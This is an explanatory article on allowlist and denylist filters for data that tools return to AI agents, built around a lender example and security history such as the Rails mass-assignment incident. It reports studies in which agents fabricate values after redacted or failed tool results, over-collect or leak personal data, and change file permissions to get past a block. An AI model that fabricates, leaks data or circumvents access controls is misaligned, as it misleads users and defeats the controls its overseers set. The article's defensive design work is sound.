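# Allowlists and Denylists for the Data That Tools Return to AI Agents

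## What a tool returns to an agent, and two ways to filter it

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is ordinary software that might query a database, fetch a web page or send an email. Tool output is everything the tool sends back to the agent, including error messages and files. Tools often return more than a task needs, and some of the surplus may be private, so developers can place a filter between the tool and the agent. The filter can use an allowlist, which passes only the listed fields, or a denylist, which passes everything except the listed fields.

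For example, a lender's tool, `get_applicant`, takes an applicant's identifier and returns a record of six fields (named values in structured data). Three hold plain facts: `name`, `rent` (1,200) and `monthly_income` (4,000). The lender wants to hide the income from the agent. The tool computes the other three fields from the income. `loan_limit` is four times the income, or 16,000. `rent_share` is the rent divided by the income, or 0.30. `can_afford` is true when the rent is at most a third of the income (here, about 1,333), so it is true for this applicant.

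### From request to result

Suppose a loan officer asks the agent whether an applicant, Jo Miller, can afford the rent. The application that runs the agent sends the model this question and a description of the available tools. The model cannot run code itself, so it replies with a structured request containing the tool name `get_applicant` and an argument that identifies Miller. The application runs the tool and sends the resulting record to the model in a second request. The model then answers or requests another tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes this sequence in five steps and lets the developer choose the format of the result, which can be JSON (the usual text format for named fields), plain text, an error code, an image or a file.

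Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, explains that the model receives the tool's schema (the description of its inputs) and the returned result, but never the code behind them. `get_applicant` can therefore read the income, compute with it and discard it, and the model will have no access to the figure unless something copies it into the result. A filter has to act after the tool finishes computing and before the application builds the next request.

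Once the record is in that request, it tends to stay in later ones, because each new request includes the original messages, the model's earlier replies and the tool results. A figure added at the first step can still be in the model's context (the text it works from) at the tenth, when the officer has moved on to a different question.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an exception, a mode in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools, holds their results in a separate runtime and returns a smaller result. A program could call `get_applicant` and return only `can_afford`. This keeps the rest of the record out of the context, but the full record has still left the lender's tool, and the model chose what to drop when it wrote the program.

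Results also reach traces, the step-by-step records that developers keep to debug an agent, and whether Miller's income is recorded there can depend on a setting in someone else's software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, has a field for the result of a tool call, which it marks as possibly sensitive and makes opt-in. The same result can appear again in the chat history recorded for the next model call, but recording that history is also opt-in. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy* page, the monitoring company's agent integrations collect tool arguments and results by default. A code change on GitHub shows that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also originally included potentially sensitive data in traces by default, including tool inputs and outputs.

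A third route is through later tool calls, because the model can copy anything in its context into the next tool's arguments. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Pokee, a commercial agent. A user asked Pokee to send an outside auditor the payment date and amount from a transaction record. The file-reading tool returned the complete record, and the agent emailed the auditor the card number and security code as well as the date and amount.

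The final answer is the channel people usually check. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) counts seven channels in all, adding messages between agents, shared memory and saved files to the ones above.

### Why tool output is a boundary

Egress is the movement of data outwards across a boundary, here from the tool and the systems behind it to the agent. Hex, in *Redaction fails open*, applies the term to tool output for a practical reason: whatever a tool returns enters the model's context, and developers frequently log that context. (Hex is itself an AI agent, which maintains a tool for reading cryptocurrency balances.)

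Filtering only an agent's final answer can miss private data that leaks earlier. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that this approach worked tolerably for chatbots, because a developer could enforce privacy by checking what the model was about to say. An agent handles data in many places before it answers. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tested teams of agents, 27.2% of runs leaked private data in the final answer, while 68.9% leaked it in the answer, in messages between agents or in shared memory. The models date from 2024, and the strict standard counted private data passed between cooperating agents as a leak. Still, a check on the answer alone would have missed a large share of the runs that leaked.

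Agents can collect unnecessary personal data even without an attacker. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 routine tasks with no malicious user, compromised tool or planted instructions. Every task had a safe path. For example, an agent could ask a tool for only the two laboratory values it needed instead of all of a patient's fields. All ten agents sometimes collected personal data beyond what the task required, from 6.77% of cases for a small Llama model to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to over-collect more (a rank correlation of 0.818), though GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected in only 20.56% of cases. Prompt instructions to respect privacy reduced over-collection only slightly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are out of date, but the correlation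 gives little reason to expect that greater competence alone will lower them.

`get_applicant` gives the agent even less room to behave well, because it can't return `can_afford` without the rest of the record. *AgentSCOPE* (2026), which breaks an agent's work into separate transfers of information, calls this over-return. It distinguishes over-return from over-query, where the agent asks for too much, and over-disclosure, where the agent passes on too much. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the violations that *AgentSCOPE* found arose at the tool-response stage.

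What happens next is partly luck. Lin and colleagues ran five existing agents, Codex and Claude Code among them, through 2,337 chains of calls in which one tool read a user's data and a later tool sent something to a third party. In 759 of them (32.48%) the agent sent data that the user had not meant to share and the task did not need. The researchers wrote their prompts to trigger such chains, so the figure describes those paths and says little about how often a typical working day produces one. Their definition of the over-exposed data is useful in its own right:

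over-exposed = (sent \ (necessary ∪ intended)) ∩ returned

The backslash means "without", ∪ joins two sets and ∩ keeps what two sets share. The last term is the important one here because it limits what the agent can over-expose, in this sense, to a subset of what the first tool returned. The agent therefore cannot over-expose a field that the tool doesn't return, however carelessly it behaves afterwards.

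### The terms, exactly

Let F be the set of fields in a tool's output on a particular call. An allowlist A lists the only fields that may pass, so the agent receives F ∩ A. A denylist D lists fields to remove, so the agent receives F \ D. A denylist can also contain patterns, such as the format of a card number, and the filter then removes matching text wherever it occurs.

Older texts call allowlists and denylists "whitelists" and "blacklists". NIST, the US standards agency, defines an allowlist as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision", and it defines the opposite, which it calls a "blocklist", in matching words. "Per policy decision" means that an element is on either list because somebody considered it and put it there.

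Under default-deny, a filter withholds anything that nobody has approved. An allowlist applies this rule to fields. For software, NIST's catalogue of security controls uses the phrase "deny-all, permit-by-exception". A guide from CodePath quotes that phrase alongside its opposite, deny-by-exception, which is the rule a denylist follows when it lets any unlisted field pass.

A filter fails open if it lets data through when it has an error or when the data contain a case that its rules do not cover. It fails closed if it withholds the data instead. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers only the first situation, in which a product hits an error and falls back to a less secure state. Hex is referring to the second when it writes that redaction fails open, since a filter that looks for known kinds of secret lets an unfamiliar kind through.

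A filter can fail closed in one of these situations and open in the other. Suppose the lender's filter uses an allowlist, but when it crashes on a malformed record, the application sends the raw record. This filter fails closed on unlisted fields and open on errors. A denylist filter that sends nothing after a crash does the reverse.

### Four controls that do a different job

Field filters are easy to confuse with the other ways developers can restrict an agent. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, treats checking inputs, controlling access and sanitizing outputs as separate duties of whoever runs the tool.

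Limits on which tools the agent may call apply before a tool returns any data. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting restricts the model to a subset of the available tools. This is also an allowlist, but it lists tools rather than the fields they return. If `get_applicant` is on it, the agent may call the tool and will receive all six fields.

Limits on arguments restrict the data an agent sends to a tool, rather than the data the tool returns. OpenAI's strict mode forces a call to match the tool's declared inputs. *ToolMinimize* (2026) goes further and strips private details that the tool doesn't need, such as an exact location when a weather service needs only the city. It found unnecessary sensitive data in 81 to 88% of the real tool calls it examined. Argument limits overlap with field filtering only when the tool accepts a list of wanted fields as an argument, as the tools in Zhang and colleagues'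 tests did. `get_applicant` accepts only an identifier, so even a minimal request returns the applicant's income.

Access control determines which records a person or program may read. For example, it might let the loan officer's agent open Miller's file but no file from another branch. Lahjouji and Colaco note that such rules can also apply to database columns. This resembles hiding a field, but here the tool does the reading. `get_applicant` must read the income column to compute `can_afford`, so a rule that barred the tool from that column would break it. The lender needs the tool to read the income without passing it to the agent, which only a control on the output can ensure.

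Limits on network addresses restrict where software can directly send or fetch data. The runtime for OpenAI's programmatic calls has no direct network access, but it still receives results from the tools its programs call. A network rule might stop an agent from posting Miller's income to an unknown server, but it would not keep the income out of the tool's result or prevent an approved email tool from sending it.

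### The two filters on one record

With no filter, the agent receives the full record. The next two columns show what it receives if the lender denies only `monthly_income`, or instead allows only `name` and `can_afford`.

| Field | No filter | Denylist: `monthly_income` | Allowlist: `name`, `can_afford` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Jo Miller | Jo Miller | Jo Miller |
| `rent` | 1,200 | 1,200 | withheld |
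| `monthly_income` | 4,000 | withheld | withheld |
| `loan_limit` | 16,000 | 16,000 | withheld |
| `rent_share` | 0.30 | 0.30 | withheld |
| `can_afford` | true | true | true |

Both filters remove the income, but the denylist leaves all three values that the tool computed from it, and the allowlist leaves one. Derived values like these can reveal something about the income.

The two lists in the table differ because their writers made different choices about `rent`, `loan_limit` and `rent_share`, so the table doesn't show that allowlists are better. A denylist of `rent`, `monthly_income`, `loan_limit` and `rent_share` would give the agent exactly what the allowlist gives it. An allowlist of every field except `monthly_income` would reproduce the denylist column, including the derived values.

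This holds for any fixed set of fields. Let U be the set of fields that somebody has considered, A the ones they approved, and D the rest of U. As long as every field in the output F belongs to U, keeping only the fields in A gives the same result as removing the fields in D (F ∩ A = F \ D). The choice between the lists is then a matter of convenience, such as which one is shorter to write.

The two outputs differ only in F \ U, the fields that nobody has considered. These fields are on neither list, so the denylist passes them and the allowlist withholds them.

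Suppose the lender's database team adds `bank_balance` to the applicant record for an unrelated purpose. `get_applicant` returns the whole record, so its output now includes the new field. If neither list changes, the four-name denylist lets the agent receive Miller's bank balance, while the two-name allowlist withholds it. If the new field were `preferred_language`, which the agent could use to write Miller a better letter, the allowlist would withhold that too until somebody noticed and approved it.

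## The argument for denying by default

Withholding `bank_balance` until somebody approves it follows a 1965 rule for deciding who could open which files on a shared computer. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) lists the rule first among five design principles for Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT: "Base the protection mechanisms on permission rather than exclusion." A year later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of eight principles for secure systems, calling it "fail-safe defaults" and crediting it to E. Glaser.

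### Three claims about mistakes

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument rests on three claims:

1. In a large system, people will give some objects too little thought.
2. If a mistake in the rules refuses access, somebody will notice quickly.
3. If a mistake in the rules allows access, it may go unnoticed, because normal use carries on as before.

The default decides what happens to objects that nobody thought about properly. Refusing them causes errors that people find and fix, while allowing them causes errors that can last for years. This argument doesn't depend on allowlist authors being more careful than denylist authors.

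Suppose the lender's developers want the agent to see `rent` but forget to add it to the allowlist. The next loan officer who asks about an applicant's rent gets no answer and complains. Now suppose the developers use a denylist and forget to add `loan_limit`, which reveals the hidden income because it is exactly four times that amount. Officers still get answers to their questions, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

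Saltzer and Schroeder also thought the default affects how designers reason. With an allowlist, someone has to argue that the agent needs a field, whereas with a denylist they have to argue that the field is dangerous, which is harder for a field like `loan_limit` that looks harmless.

### Ranum's case against listing what is bad

Thirty years later the firewall designer Marcus Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, put "Default Permit" first. His main example was the early internet firewall, where administrators blocked a few services they knew to be risky, such as remote login and file transfer, and let everything else through. Whenever someone found a weakness in an unblocked service, the administrators had to block that service before an attacker exploited the weakness.

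"Enumerating Badness", the habit of cataloguing every known threat, was second on the list. Ranum compared the 75,000 or more viruses that a typical antivirus product recognised with the 30 or so legitimate programs on his own computer. Listing the 30 and refusing the rest would have been far less work and would also have stopped viruses that nobody had catalogued yet. When managers objected that their networks were too complicated for such a list, Ranum replied that they ought to know what their technology was doing.

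The comparison of 75,000 with 30 does not carry over well to tool output. Most fields in a business record are harmless, so the list of sensitive fields may well be shorter than the list of harmless ones. Attackers also write new viruses to get past the existing list, whereas new database fields usually come from colleagues who aren't trying to evade it. But a denylist of fields still goes out of date, as a list of viruses does. It needs an update whenever a new sensitive field appears, and until then the field reaches the agent.

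### How much an allowlist saves

A small model shows where the saving comes from, using assumed figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Each software release adds *n* = 20 fields to the records that a tool returns, and *s* = 5% of the new fields are sensitive, or one per release. Reviewers fail to recognise a sensitive field *m* = 10% of the time.

With a denylist, reviewers look at all 20 fields and block the ones they recognise as sensitive. The expected number of leaked fields per release is

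*n* × *s* × *m* = 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1

or five over 50 releases. With an allowlist, developers request only the fields that the agent needs. If they request *k* = 4 of the 20, and reviewers make the same mistakes as before, the expected number is

*k* × *s* × *m* = 4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02

or one over 50 releases. The allowlist leaks a fifth as much because developers asked for a fifth of the fields. If they request all 20, *k* equals *n* and the gain disappears.

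The gain also shrinks if the requested fields are more sensitive than the rest. If the one sensitive field in each release is always among the four that developers ask for, the allowlist leaks 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 fields per release, the same as the denylist. This could easily happen at a lender, where the fields most useful for judging a loan tend to be about money.

So far the model has assumed that reviewers see every new field, which favors the denylist. Saltzer and Schroeder's first claim was that they won't. If the database team tells the reviewers about only half of the new fields, the denylist passes the other ten without review. Those ten contain 0.5 sensitive fields on average, and the reviewed ten leak another 0.05. The allowlist withholds any field that nobody has requested, whether or not the database team has reported it.

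| Filter | Fields reviewed per release | Leaks per release | Leaks in 50 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist, every new field reviewed | 20 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Denylist, half the new fields reviewed | 10 | 0.55 | 27.5 |
| Allowlist, 4 fields requested | 4 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Allowlist, all 20 fields requested | 20 | 0.1 | 5 |

Based on these numbers, unseen fields matter more than reviewers' errors. An allowlist is most useful where one team changes the data and another maintains the filter.

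### The Rails trial

The closest thing to a historical test of the argument involves data coming into a system. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, offered a shortcut called mass assignment, which copied all the values submitted in a web form into a database record at once. An attacker could add a value for a field that wasn't on the form, such as a new creation date, and Rails would store it.

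Developers could prevent this with an allowlist command, `attr_accessible`, or a denylist command, `attr_protected`, but Rails turned on neither by default, according to *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate* (Willis, 2012). A 2008 article had already reported that four of the five most popular Rails applications were vulnerable.

On March 1, 2012, a developer named Egor Homakov asked the Rails project to make developers use the allowlist. A maintainer closed the request, writing that the existing default had more advantages than the alternative and that securing an application was its developer's job. Three days later, Homakov exploited mass assignment on GitHub, which hosts the Rails code. GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* explains that he added his own key to the Rails project through a form for updating keys, which let him add a file to its code. GitHub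 fixed the form in about an hour, and the Rails maintainers soon changed their minds about the default.

The episode supports two of Saltzer and Schroeder's claims. GitHub employed some of the most experienced Rails developers in the world, and they still overlooked a form. The mistake caused no trouble in normal use, so it remained until somebody exploited it in public. Every developer already had the tools to prevent the problem, as the maintainer had said, but this had not been enough. PHP, a language for building websites, had gone through a similar dispute over a default that let web forms set a program's variables, and its developers eventually removed the feature.

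*Rails 3.2.3 has been released!* (2012) announced that allowlisting would be on by default only in newly created applications, leaving existing ones unchanged. The code change behind it, Ruby on Rails' *Whitelist all attribute assignment by default*, also changed the command that generates a new model (the code for one kind of record). The command now wrote an allowlist of every field the developer had named, except references to other records. A developer who accepted that list had approved nearly everything, which is the case in the last row of the table above.

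A later design made omissions easier to notice. *Strong parameters* (2012), by dhh, described a system planned for Rails 4.0 in which developers list the permitted fields where a request arrives. If they forget, the program stops with an error. *attr_accessible to Strong Parameters*, an upgrade guide, suggests raising that error during development and testing but only logging it in production, so that a developer's oversight does not affect customers.

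Both kinds of list have had bugs. In 2013 a security notice, *Circumvention of attr_protected*, warned that a specially crafted request could get past the denylist in every version of Rails. Applications that used the allowlist `attr_accessible` were unaffected. However, makandra describes a 2014 flaw in Rails 4 that let two commands skip the newer allowlist, strong parameters.

Nobody seems to have counted how many Rails applications were vulnerable before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The problem has continued in other frameworks since the debate. In *Mining REST APIs for Potential Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities*, Mazidi, Corradini and Ghafari (2024) compared the fields that 100 web services return with the fields they accept, and flagged 25 services as possibly vulnerable. They could check only six of these and confirmed nine vulnerable operations, though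 at least three of the six were built to be insecure, for teaching or testing. Their one false alarm came from a service whose code accepted three named fields and rejected all others. They nevertheless advise developers to use a denylist.

### When the agent meets the refusal first

A developer sees an error in Rails and can correct the list, but a tool's output goes to an agent, and the loan officer learns that a field is missing only if the agent mentions it. Saltzer and Schroeder's claim that people quickly notice a mistaken refusal therefore depends on how agents behave when data is missing.

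Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They made a model call a tool to look up an exact value, such as an account balance, and then returned a result without that value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the result could not support, or gave a false reason for not answering. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each figure below comes from 86 questions.

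| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Success, with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Success, with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Success, with no data at all | 8.1% |
| An explicit error | 0.0% |

A filter that masks values produces the first of these results, and one that drops fields produces something close to the second. The 45.3% somewhat overstates the danger, because Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that repeated the placeholder as if it were the value. Those answers are less dangerous because an officer who reads that the rent is "[REDACTED]" will realise that something is wrong, which won't happen with a plausible but wrong figure such as 1,150.

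Newer agents have the same weakness. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents, including DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2,100 runs with a planned tool fault. When the tool returned an incomplete but plausible result, the agents presented a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. When the system refused permission outright, the agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%.

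The incomplete results in that study had rows cut off or numbers altered, so they are only similar to the output of a filter that removes fields. But in a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed only what the tool returned and kept the tasks and the timing of the fault the same, which makes the cause fairly clear. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial result and in 16.0% after an explicit denial.

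An agent has little reason to suspect a filter when a field is absent, because tools often return incomplete data even without one. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools, found that missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. The code an agent writes to process a result can further hide the gap. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes programs that checked for a column, did not find it, and reported an average of 0.0 or a count of zero customers. If an agent used such code to average a withheld `rent` column, it could tell the lender that its applicants pay no rent.

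Agents fill gaps in more than tool results. In *System 1 agents* (2026), users left out a value that a tool required, and even the most accurate language-model setup invented it in 27.6% of cases. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two benchmarks and found that in 8 failures on one and 11 on the other, the agent had acted without first getting the information it needed. Sometimes it had found the right document but assumed what was in it.

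An agent can also work around a refusal. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped their agents from changing the permissions on a blocked file. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The block in that experiment was an artificial fault, so removing it counted as success. If the lender had blocked the file on purpose, an agent that changed the permissions would have defeated the control. The lender can run a filter where its agent can't edit it, but if the agent also has a general database tool, it may use that tool to look up the missing field.

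### Making refusals visible

These results suggest that a filter should indicate what it withholds. It could return a short notice that `rent` exists but is unavailable to the agent, instead of silently dropping the field. *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may access, returns an error describing the denied access. The developer can then have the agent ask the user for permission or look for another way to do the task. The system also logs how permissions are used, which matters for a field filter too because the people who can correct the list are rarely part of the conversation.

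Instructions to the agent help once it can see that data is missing. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% across all types of failure. Kaynar and colleagues tested a more general instruction to be honest, which cut fabrication after a permission error from about 15% to 6%. After a partial result, the agents did not notice the gap and so could not report it, and the rate went from 38% to 40%.

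A notice can itself reveal information. An early version of Multics warned users when they added an unregistered person to a file's access list. According to Saltzer, the designers dropped the warning because anyone could use it to find out who was registered. A filter could leak information in the same way if it included a notice that `bankruptcy_date` was withheld only when an applicant's record contained one. The lender can avoid this by sending the same list of withheld fields with every record.

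Even a refusal that the tool reports openly can keep an agent from finishing its task. In Kaynar and colleagues' permission-denied runs, the agents reached the correct answer only 6.6% of the time, although the researchers had designed every task with another route to it. A visible refusal helps people find mistakes in an allowlist, but it still delays the work until somebody corrects them.

### What guidance asks for

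NIST's "deny-all, permit-by-exception" rule covers which programs a computer may run. Extending it to the fields in a tool's output is reasonable but goes beyond the rule's wording. Either an allowlist or a denylist could meet the MCP specification's requirement to sanitize outputs.

Researchers have begun to apply Saltzer and Schroeder's list to agents more directly. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) build a framework on four principles. Fail-safe defaults is not one of them, but the design comes close to it in practice. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent that starts with no personal information, and a separate component decides what to give it. When a disclosure looks unjustified, the component withholds the data, and the system may ask the user for a reason to release it. The researchers consider it important to soften refusals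 in this way because people tend to disable security controls that get in their way.

### The best case for a denylist

Saltzer broke the rule himself in Multics, which let the owner of a file give access to a whole project team except for one named person. That exception is a denylist with a single entry. Saltzer conceded in a footnote that it violated the principle and risked undetected errors. The alternative was to list every other member of the team, which he called "clumsy", and someone would have had to update that list whenever a person joined.

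The security writer Bruce Schneier generalised the point in his half of *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, a published debate with Ranum. His everyday example of an allowlist is locks and keys, since few people should be able to open a given door. He contrasts this with places that admit almost everyone, such as casinos, which use denylists. A denylist would similarly suit a tool that returns a public product catalogue in which only the supplier's price is private. An agent that helps customers choose a product may benefit from any of the other fields, including ones added later.

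The earlier model gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. Of the 20 new fields in each release, developers do not request 16, and about 15.2 of those are harmless. If one in twenty of the harmless fields would have helped the agent, the allowlist withholds 0.76 useful fields and prevents 0.08 leaks per release compared with a fully reviewed denylist. On these assumptions, the allowlist is worth using only if a leak does more than 9.5 times (0.76 ÷ 0.08) as much harm as a missing useful field.

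Leaking an applicant's income or bank balance is probably easily harmful enough to justify an allowlist, but leaking a supplier's price might not be. An allowlist is also easier to justify if reviewers miss new fields. When they see only half of them, the allowlist prevents 0.53 leaks per release instead of 0.08, and a leak needs to be only about 1.4 times as harmful as a missing field to justify using one. The case for a denylist is therefore strongest when most of the data is harmless, a leak would do little damage, and the people who maintain the list reliably hear about every new field.

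## How denylists work and what they miss

Even a complete denylist works only if the filter can find the data it describes. The filter can look for fields by name, deleting `monthly_income` whatever its value. It can also search the values for text that looks like a phone number, a person's name or a diagnosis. Searching by content and masking the matches is usually called redaction.

Suppose the lender adds a tool called `get_application`. It returns an applicant's current record, part of an earlier application and a note that a loan officer typed:

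```json
{
  "applicant": {
    "name": "Jo Miller",
    "rent": 1200,
    "monthly_income": 4000
  },
  "last_application": {
    "date": "2024-05-02",
    "monthly_income": 3600
  },
  "note": "Jo takes home four thousand a month. Sister Ana Reyes (412-555-0142) may co-sign. Off work until June after surgery."
}
```

The lender wants to keep Miller's income and health from the agent, along with the sister's name and number.

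### Blocking by name

A name filter works in four steps:

1. It parses the response into objects, lists and values.
2. It visits every field, including those inside nested objects and lists.
3. It compares the field's name or path with the denylist and deletes the field if they match.
4. It turns what is left back into text for the agent.

A path is the chain of names that leads to a field. If the denylist contains the path `applicant.monthly_income`, the filter deletes the 4,000 but leaves the 3,600 in `last_application`. If the denylist contains the bare name `monthly_income`, the filter deletes both. But blocking a common bare name can delete fields the agent should see. If the lender later adds a `co_signer` object and blocks `name` to hide the sister's name, the filter deletes Miller's name too.

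Neither rule applies to the note, which gives the income in words. Both rules also depend on the response keeping its current form. The table shows whether sensitive data gets through in six cases.

| Case | Path rule | Bare-name rule |
|---|---|---|
| `last_application` holds an older copy of the income | Passes | Blocked |
| The database team adds `annual_bonus` | Passes | Passes |
| A developer renames `monthly_income` to `monthlyIncome` | Passes | Passes |
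| A new field, `employer_reply`, holds another service's response as one string | Passes | Passes |
| A second tool returns the record inside a list, behind the same filter | Passes | Blocked |
| A second tool returns the record with no filter | Passes | Passes |

The rename is easy to overlook because the rule used to be correct. The filter finds no match, deletes nothing and reports no error, unless the developers make it reject any response that lacks an expected field (see the next section). A looser rule could delete any field with "income" in its name, regardless of capitalization. That rule would still work after the rename, but it would also delete `income_verified`, a yes-or-no field that the agent may need, and it would still let `salary` through.

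The denylist misses `employer_reply` for a different reason. The field contains a JSON object stored as text, which may include its own `monthly_income`. A filter that parses only the outer response treats that text as a single value and never checks the names inside it.

The second tool might be `search_applicants`, which looks people up by surname and returns a list. The income's path is now `results[0].applicant.monthly_income`, so the path rule no longer matches. A rule that uses the bare name still matches if the developers apply the filter to every tool, not just to `get_application`. Neither rule matches fields that a tool computes from the income, such as `loan_limit`. A later section covers those fields.

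### Excessive data exposure

Web developers had this problem long before agents. Programs usually fetch data from a web service through an interface called an API. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranked "excessive data exposure" third on its 2019 list of the main risks to APIs. OWASP's *Testing for Excessive Data Exposure* traces it to developers who send whole database objects and rely on the receiving app to hide the sensitive parts. The app's users see only the intended fields, but anyone who inspects the traffic can read the rest. An agent gets the raw response, including the fields an app would have hidden.

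In one example from OWASP's 2019 list, a mobile app requests a comment on an article and also receives personal data about the comment's author, because the code converted the author's whole record to JSON with a general-purpose function. OWASP advises developers to pick which properties to return. It warns that automatic tools usually can't detect the problem, because telling legitimate data from surplus data takes a deep understanding of the application. Anyone writing a denylist needs the same understanding. Testing has improved since then. A thesis by Pan introduces EDEFuzz, which looks for surplus data by comparing related responses from a web service.

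In 2023 OWASP merged the category with mass assignment, the weakness behind the GitHub incident, to form API3:2023, "Broken Object Property Level Authorization". According to the release notes, which Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes, the root cause of both is that software fails to check permissions for individual properties of an object. A service might correctly confirm that an officer may open Miller's file but never check which fields the officer may see. *Broken Object Property Level Authorization*, a summary of the merged category, notes that developers also need to define the contents of error responses.

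Django, a Python framework for building websites, warns against lists of exclusions. A developer who builds a web form from a database model can name the fields to include or the fields to leave out. Django's *Creating forms from models* strongly recommends naming the fields to include. It says that including every field, or removing only some, is "known to be much less secure", and gives GitHub as an example. The risk is greatest when developers add fields to the model later, and the mistake may not be visible on the page. The release notes for Django 1.6 "strongly discouraged" the exclusion option, but the framework still offers it to developers who can guarantee that the concern doesn't apply to them.

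Django's warning is about data that users submit, but it also applies to tool output, because a list of exclusions goes out of date there too.

### The Spoutible leak

In January 2024, somebody collected 207,000 user records from the API of Spoutible, a social network, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Spoutible Data Breach*. Troy Hunt, who created Have I Been Pwned, then looked at what the API returned for his own account. As he recounts in *How Spoutible's Leaky API Spurted out a Deluge of Personal Data*, the endpoint supplied the small profile box that appears when a user hovers over somebody's name. Besides the expected username and biography, it returned the email address, IP address, phone number, a scrambled copy of the password and the secret that generates two-factor login codes.

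Hunt suggests that a framework may have picked up every attribute of the user record. He doesn't indicate that Spoutible had a denylist, but the leak shows what one would have had to catch. Most developers would think to block `password` and `email`. They might not think of `em_code`, a string of 40 letters and digits. Hunt guessed from experience that it was a password-reset token, and confirmed this by using it to reset his own password. Anyone with that value could take over the account immediately, without the old password or a two-factor code, so a denylist that missed only `em_code` would still have left every account open to takeover.

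The response also contained a field called `cross_posting_auth`. The person who reported the leak said it held access tokens for other social networks. Hunt could not confirm this, and Spoutible said the values were encrypted. The company had announced posting to other networks only a couple of months earlier, so a denylist written before then would probably have missed the field. A second endpoint, which listed live audio rooms, returned the same personal data, so filtering only the profile box would have left that data exposed.

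Spoutible fixed the API within about four hours of Hunt's first message. The new response was over 80% smaller, which suggests that an allowlist of the fields the profile box needed would have been shorter than a denylist of the fields to hide. *Issue 240* of an API security newsletter called the leak an "epic example" of excessive data exposure.

### Searching by content

Redaction ignores where data sits and examines what it looks like. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, describe a typical sequence:

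1. One or more detectors search the text and mark each stretch that looks sensitive, with a type such as "person" or "phone number".
2. Where marked stretches overlap, the software keeps the one that starts first, or the longer one if they start together.
3. It replaces each stretch with a placeholder such as `PERSON_1`, and uses the same placeholder whenever that value appears again.

Consistent placeholders let the model tell that Miller and the sister are different people without learning who they are.

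The simplest detector is a regular expression, a pattern of characters such as three digits, then three more, then four. That pattern would find only the phone number in the note. Extra checks can reduce false alarms. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) treats a 16-digit number as a payment card only if it passes the checksum that real card numbers satisfy, and a string as a driver's licence only if a phrase such as "license number" appears within 60 characters.

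Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label people, places and organisations from their context. It could find "Ana Reyes" even if the name isn't on a list. It can also mislabel other words as people. The model that Yashwant and colleagues used sometimes labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person.

A language-model detector follows written instructions about what to remove, so it can look for ideas as well as formats and names. It either lists the sensitive passages or rewrites the text with those passages masked. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so bc2, a system described in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), rejects the output and tries again if the text outside the masked passages differs too much from the original. If the detector runs on another company's servers, the lender has to send that company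 the unredacted note.

The table shows what each method could find in the note at best, assuming that the entity model looks only for people.

| Text in the note | Regular expression | Named-entity model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412-555-0142 | Found | Missed | Found |
| Ana Reyes | Missed | Found | Found |
| after surgery | Missed | Missed | Found |
| four thousand a month | Missed | Missed | Found, if the instructions cover income |

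Content searches work less well on the structured part of the response. The value 4000 has no distinctive format, so only a detector that also reads the field's name could identify it as an income.

### How much redactors find

The usual measure of a detector is recall, the share of sensitive items it finds. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial records such as emails, chat transcripts and log entries, and tested five detectors on 1,000 of them, 40 in each of 25 languages. The paper's high-sensitivity group includes health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

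| Detector | Method | Recall on high-sensitivity items |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit | Patterns and a named-entity model | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Multilingual entity model | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Model trained to label personal data | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with instructions | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model with instructions | 0.77 |

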